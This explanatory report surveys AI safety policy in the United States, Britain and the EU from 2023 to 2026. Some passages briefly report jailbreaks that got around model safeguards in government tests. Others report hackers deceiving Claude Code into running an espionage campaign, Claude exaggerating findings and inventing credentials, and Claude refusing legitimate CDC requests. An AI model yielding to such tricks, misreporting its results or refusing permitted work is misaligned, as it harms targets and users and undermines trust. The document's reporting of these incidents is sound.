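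The state assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on August 28, 2024, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Three advocacy groups led the campaign for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Wiener mainly argued that the large companies had already promised to test their models for catastrophic risks, and that the bill would make them keep the promise. Supporters also said that the $100 million condition spared startups and that Congress was doing nothing. After obtaining amendments, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

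OpenAI opposed the bill. Fifteen months after Altman had endorsed federal licensing, the company argued that the federal government should set rules on national security risks and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Some academics worried that it would harm open-weight models, because a developer might be held responsible for what others did with modified copies. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

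Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, for reasons that differed somewhat from the industry's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in national security. He objected to the bill's threshold because covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where a system was used and applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. IBM had made a similar argument to the Senate.

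The first objection was fair, but the obvious remedy was a law covering more models, which the bill's other opponents would have liked even less. The second objection applies better to software that screens job applicants than to a chatbot, because someone looking for help with a pathogen can ask in an ordinary chat window, which nobody would classify as a high-risk setting.

Newsom wanted any rule to rest on "empirical evidence and science". There was some by then, and it pointed in different directions.

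### The evidence on misuse at the time

In June 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and named companies that might not screen DNA orders. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the students would have learned the same from a search engine.

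Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee on July 25, 2023. His company had spent six months with biosecurity specialists examining what its models knew about making biological weapons. He said the models could already supply some steps that were hard to find in textbooks or online, though not reliably. He thought there was a substantial risk that they would be able to supply all of them in two to three years.

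Two studies in January 2024 supplied the missing comparison between people who had a language model as well as the internet and people who had only the internet. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the RAND Corporation had 12 teams of three plan a biological attack over seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were between teams with a language model and teams without one. OpenAI gave planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the average score was 0.88 points higher for biologists with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

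These results were reassuring about the models of 2023, but both studies had so few participants that either could easily have missed a modest effect. No participant did laboratory work, so the studies could not show whether a better plan would lead to a weapon.

The cyber evidence was stronger but still limited. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI said they had closed accounts used by five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models for research, translation, fixing code and drafting deceptive emails. Two months later Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested whether models could exploit 15 publicly known software flaws. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when it was given a description of the flaw, but only 7% when it had to find the flaw itself. The other models they tested exploited none.

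All these results are now out of date. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialties. Developers introduced extra biological safeguards that year, within Amodei's two to three years, but this did not prove him right. The 7% figure for finding flaws became outdated even sooner, since the agent that Bengio and colleagues described found 77%.

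An official who read the studies in early 2024 could reasonably have decided against restricting models. But each study covered only the models its authors had used, so the findings were a poor reason to leave later models untested.

### The AI Safety Institute and the National Security Memorandum

By then the government had a body to do such testing. The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, as ministers met for Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, was part of NIST, an agency that writes standards and does not regulate companies. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director in February 2024. Congress allowed it up to $10 million that year, about a tenth of what a developer might spend to train one model covered by SB 1047. In the Senate roadmap, senators asked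 for more money for the institute and for repairs to NIST's buildings, which had been backlogged for years.

On August 29, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Both companies could still release a model regardless of what the institute found. Google and Meta announced no such agreement that year.

The institute and its British counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October. The testers used publicly known tricks to get around the model's safeguards, which worked in most cases, and published this result about four weeks after the release. In December the two institutes reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best of the earlier models they compared it with. OpenAI had suggested this kind of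 measurement in 2019, and the government took nearly six years to begin it.

Biden then tried to make the arrangement part of national security policy. In his National Security Memorandum of October 24, 2024, he made the institute the companies' main point of contact for voluntary testing and gave it 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the developers cooperated. He directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the Department of Energy to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. He also told intelligence agencies to help protect American AI companies from foreign spies and pressed the military to adopt the companies' products faster.

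This division of work resembles the one in President Trump's order of June 2026, under which the NSA decides which models have dangerous cyber abilities. The main difference is that in 2024 a civilian institute managed relations with the companies. In both cases, developers took part voluntarily.

The 180 days ran into April 2025, but Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, his first day back in office, which also ended the reporting rule. Three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Commerce had not finished its permanent rule, and the temporary one had lasted less than a year. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was probably the first model widely thought to have passed 10^26 operations. It came out in February 2025, after the reporting requirement had ended.

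## January 2025 to March 2026: deregulation in Washington

The reporting rule had been the only federal requirement for developers of frontier models. Trump did not replace it, so officials again knew only what developers chose to tell them.

### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with a long list of Biden's other orders, most of which had nothing to do with AI. He gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He called existing policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and wanted AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but he named no company or model that Biden's rules had held back.

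The review Trump ordered required agencies to drop or change only those actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the goal of American "dominance" in AI. White House advisers had 180 days to write an action plan, and the Office of Management and Budget had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The new memos, published in April 2025, kept Biden's requirements that each agency have a chief AI officer and test AI before using it in decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The administration therefore accepted compulsory tests for the government's own software, but it dropped even a reporting requirement for the companies that built the strongest models.

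Trump left Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 in place for the time being, along with the main controls on chip sales to China. But in May 2025, the Commerce Department abandoned a rule from Biden's last days in office, just before companies had to comply with it. The rule would have limited chip sales worldwide and required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

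Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy on February 11, 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and argued that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to keep out competitors. Altman's request for licensing in 2023 gives this suspicion some support, but OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, which would have applied to them but not to most startups.

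The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Most of its roughly 90 recommendations concerned faster adoption, data centers, electricity and exports of American technology. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, but it acknowledged that the most powerful models might create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a list close to the one in Biden's order. It called for CAISI to test for these dangers in partnership with developers, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Although the Trump and Biden administrations largely agreed on which misuses to fear, they disagreed on whether companies should have to tell the government about them.

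On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met the government's definition of truthful and politically neutral. He was willing to put conditions on developers when the government was their customer.

### What changed when the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on June 3, 2025. The institute stayed inside NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with developers, but it gained no power to compel a company to hand over a model. NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, a role Biden had already given it.

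The institute's priorities changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the renamed institute, CAISI, would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to test for safety and vulnerabilities. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick narrowed the risks to "demonstrable" ones, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also directed CAISI to examine foreign models for hidden back doors and other malicious behavior, and to oppose what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The Action Plan later asked NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

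Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more oversight of AI, was more positive. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the change as the old mission continuing under a new name.

Later events support the advocacy group on testing. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two previously unknown vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Later that month CAISI published a study of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of these models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around the safeguards, compared with 8%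 for American models. Carvao's reading fits the rest of the brief better, especially the instruction to oppose foreign rules.

### The attempts to stop state rules

State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025. House Republicans responded by adding a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws regulating AI to the year's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but it included no federal rule to replace the state ones. The House passed the bill by one vote on May 22.

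In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules for budget bills. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies and help China. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law restricting AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz but abandoned it a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the moratorium.

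The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters of preemption voted to remove the provision once they knew they had lost. Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to pass preemption through the annual defense bill and failed. Much of the pressure for it came from technology companies and investors.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and agencies to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centers and states' own purchases of AI.

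The White House published the resulting legislative framework on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI and from penalizing developers for other people's illegal use of their models. It opposed creating a new federal regulator. It wanted national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models, but did not ask Congress to make developers test their models or report on them.

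### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Meanwhile, the two states with the most ambitious bills had passed them. In California, Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 includes all three, but it omits SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

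SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks. The state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban and made the law similar to California's.

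| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if they earn more than $500 million a year | The same |
| What they publish | A framework for catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model | A similar framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
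| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The largest developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the laws mainly stopped them from quietly dropping their promises. The laws also restored some of the reporting that Trump had ended. But the reports go to state offices, which have no classified intelligence and little experience with weapons.

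### Anthropic's report on an AI-run espionage campaign

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each intrusion. The hackers had deceived the model by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defenses. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts and informed victims and the authorities.

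If Anthropic was right, it took state hackers less than two years to go from asking a model for help with research and translation to having it carry out most of an attack.

Outside specialists had trouble checking this because Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that security companies usually share to help others look for the same intruders. Some researchers doubted the percentage and pointed out that hackers had been automating much of their work for decades. Anthropic also had to correct its claim that the model had made thousands of requests per second; it had made thousands in total, often several per second. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-weight models out of existence.

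Anthropic weakened its own account by reporting that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the hackers had to check its results. None of the critics showed that the campaign had not happened. The weakest part of the account is the 80 to 90% figure, which nobody outside the company could verify.

The government learned of the campaign because Anthropic chose to tell it. SB 53 was not yet in force and probably would not have required a report anyway. Its definition of a critical incident centers on deaths, injuries and models that escape or deceive their developers, and does not cover stolen data alone.

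### The Pentagon's contracts and its January 2026 strategy

Security agencies were adopting the same models quickly. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

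On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War. As The Cipher Brief summarized the strategy, moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered officials to add a clause allowing "any lawful use" to every AI services contract.

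Congress had just asked the Pentagon to think further ahead about AI. Section 1535 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, required the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the other members are senior officers and officials.

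The committee has to meet at least every three months. Its subject is AI more advanced than anything that exists, including "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Its members must:

- forecast how such systems might develop and what adversaries might do with them
- write a policy for testing, adopting and governing them
- work out how commanders could override them
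- plan defenses against an enemy's use of them

The committee's assignment is serious, and few other American laws are as forward-looking. But the committee has no authority over developers, and the law does not reserve any seats for outside scientists. Its report is due on January 31, 2027, more than a year after Hegseth told the department to hurry. The committee's mandate ends eleven months after that due date.

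### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its new platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Claude Gov's terms had always contained both limits, and officials had never before treated them as a security risk.

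Dario Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible things that existing law "was not written to address". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they were arguing mainly about who decides which uses are allowed. "Any lawful use" leaves that decision to the government's lawyers, while a contractual ban gives the supplier a say.

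Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company. Both allowed up to six months for the military to stop using Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

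Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on almost all its claims. The law in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. The government had claimed that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, but later dropped that argument. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or change a model it has delivered, and it can enforce its limits only through the contract.

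Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, she permanently blocked that designation and the related actions by other agencies.

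The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military supply during a war (quoted in MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026)). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

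The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it applies even without bad intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse some tasks as manipulation, although he accepted that the company had "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought this law also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

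The judges were applying different laws, but they also read the same events differently. The majority gave weight to an incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also thought the Pentagon had reason to worry about Anthropic's attitude to military operations. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation in question. The majority decided that Hegseth acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, while Lin saw retaliation for the company's public statements.

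On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while other agencies may use Anthropic's products.

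### A supplier the government does not control

Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a research group close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse to do business with it. But he objects when a supplier the military relies on keeps control over lawful uses of its product, because a commander cannot plan an operation around software that might not carry out an order.

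This is a real problem, and changing suppliers only partly solves it because it applies to every large developer. An army that buys a missile decides where to fire it, but a language model's developer trains it before delivery, which influences what it will refuse to do. The Pentagon can test each version before using it, but it cannot inspect the weights to find every case in which the model will refuse, and it depends on the developer for the next version. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could turn a law associated with hostile suppliers against any American company whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

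The government had other suppliers, as Hegseth told Amodei, but it could not do without Anthropic for long. Six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA soon started using it. On April 17, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. The government depended on whichever company had the best model that month, which made a permanent ban hard to keep.

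Punishing the company also gave other developers a reason to withhold warnings from the government. Officials rely on developers to tell them where a model is likely to fail, and Amodei's doubts about autonomous weapons were information of that kind. Other developers could see what happened to a supplier that wrote such a warning into its contract and defended it in public.

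## Britain, the European Union and China

The US government could stop Anthropic's models in June 2026 because Anthropic is an American company. Britain and the European Union relied mostly on foreign developers that were subject to orders from Washington. China had its own developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots there. Britain, the EU and China were all working on AI before ChatGPT's launch, but they worried about different dangers and chose different powers.

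### Bletchley and the British testing institute

Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 was mostly about research, skills and persuading companies to use AI. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, such as those for privacy and competition, and proposed no new law. A month later it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the largest models, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth later became the taskforce's chair. By June, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised to give Britain early access to their models.

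On November 1 and 2, 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration imposed no legal duties. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release.

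Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). A week before the summit, he had argued against rushing to regulate, saying that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He wanted the institute to supply that understanding. His case for waiting was coherent, but it depended on companies giving the institute access to their models.

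UK AISI tests models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers, who have no legal obligation to take part, and sends them its findings. Developers usually give the testers an online connection to the model rather than its weights. They sometimes switch off the safeguards so that testers can measure what the model can do, including tasks it would otherwise refuse. Developers get free work from specialists, many of whom used to work for AI companies, and can tell customers that outsiders examined the model. The institute also works with British security agencies, which know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies don't. It does not certify models as safe and cannot delay a release.

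Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not given UK AISI access to their models before release. Cooperation improved later that year, when the institute tested Anthropic and OpenAI models jointly with its American counterpart. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organizations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The minister also mentioned £500 million of state investment in British AI companies.

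In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute changed its name and priorities in much the same way four months later. The British institute kept its agreements with developers, and in 2026 it was measuring how much of a cyberattack new models could carry out.

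### The frontier AI bill that has not appeared

The Labour Party won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's planned laws, Labour promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*.

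The British government originally planned a short bill requiring companies to submit their models to UK AISI for testing. According to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, ministers postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and to avoid discouraging investment. Kyle then planned a broader bill for the next session that would also cover copyright. This tied the testing requirement to a much angrier dispute, in which the government's opponents included Elton John and Paul McCartney.

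Neither bill appeared. In May 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was "ensuring robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. IBM had recommended the same approach to the US Senate in 2023. Under this approach, no British regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model before someone decides how to use it.

In September 2026 the weakness of voluntary access became obvious. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without giving it to UK AISI. The institute's director told Parliament that no organization outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's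 *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long this would last, he said a country that relies on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

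A British testing law would have helped less than its supporters might expect. Parliament can forbid a company to sell a model in Britain until UK AISI has examined it, but it cannot make an American company hand over a model that the US government has told it to keep in the United States. The company could launch everywhere else first. A law would still help in ordinary times, because developers could no longer skip the test for convenience, and UK AISI could require changes, which it can now only recommend.

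Two parliamentary committees asked for new laws that autumn. On September 14 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* pointed out that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor prevent a dangerous release. The committee wanted stricter duties for riskier systems, prior approval for some of them and outright bans on certain uses. Most of its evidence was about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, was less worried about those subjects and told the committee that the difficulties were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The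 Regulation Of AI*.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee looked more closely at frontier models. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any legal right to examine a model, duty to report incidents or power to halt a model's use. The committee also noted that voluntary cooperation does not resolve disagreements between a company and the government about whether a model is safe.

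Ministers moved toward legislation in small steps. In August, Narayan said they would consider legislating if voluntary arrangements stopped working. In October he proposed amending a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to require organizations to report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that favors stronger regulation, replied that the proposal involved "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She noted that the reporting duty might apply only to victims, such as hospitals and power companies.

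On November 30 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point". He proposed that developers report incidents and let independent experts assess how they manage risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. But he wanted countries to agree on these safeguards at a G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, after the fourth anniversary of the Bletchley summit. Meanwhile, Britain had no frontier AI bill of its own.

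### How the EU added general-purpose models to its law

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted systems by their intended use. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as government "social scoring" of citizens, and to put strict duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants or running a power grid. It proposed few or no duties for most other software.

Language models did not fit this scheme. If a company built another developer's model into hiring software, it would have had to prove the software was safe, even though it could not change the model or inspect how it was trained. National governments noticed the problem before ChatGPT drew much attention to it. On December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, their ministers agreed that some of the high-risk duties should extend to general-purpose AI, and left the Commission to work out how. In June 2023 the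 European Parliament went further and voted for separate duties on the developers of foundation models.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped the European Union from regulating AI models themselves. They proposed that the law regulate only how the models were used, and that developers write their own codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer in Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The French and German governments feared that burdensome rules would ruin these companies before they could compete with the Americans. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022.

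The Parliament's negotiators objected that codes without penalties would leave most of the compliance work to the smaller European companies that build products with the models. This argument was strong because the French and German position protected two developers but might harm thousands of their customers. The two sides compromised on December 8, agreeing on light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for those that pose "systemic risk". President Emmanuel Macron complained afterwards that Europe was regulating things it would no longer invent.

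The negotiators used a compute threshold to decide which models get the heavier duties. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. A model with one trillion parameters crosses the EU threshold after about 1.7 trillion training tokens, compared with 17 trillion for Biden's.

Llama 3.1 and, on Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 were above the European threshold but below the American one, while DeepSeek V3 was below both. But the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list if it judges the model equally capable, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. This flexibility addresses part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047 but makes the rule less predictable.

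A developer on the list must test its model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the code of practice the Commission published in July 2025 promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law, but they have to find their own way to show that they do.

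The act does not cover systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and several of them insisted on keeping that power. A French intelligence agency can therefore use a model in ways the act would forbid a French employer. A commercial developer must still assess whether its model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, because it sells the same model to the public. In effect, the EU treats those dangers as a matter of product safety. Its threshold is public, unlike the American threshold for covered models. A civilian office enforces it but has no intelligence service of its own to report what foreign hackers are doing with the models.

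### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

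The AI Office first used these powers that month, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

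In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. An open letter that month urged EU leaders to go further and, where necessary, use tests, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories, who included Stuart Russell, also pointed out that the strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs people who can check those declarations (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

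By early December the Commission had announced no fines against frontier model developers and no orders to withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and a request for information is the usual first step. Still, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research group that had called for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also had a reason for caution unrelated to AI safety. In the summer, when it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

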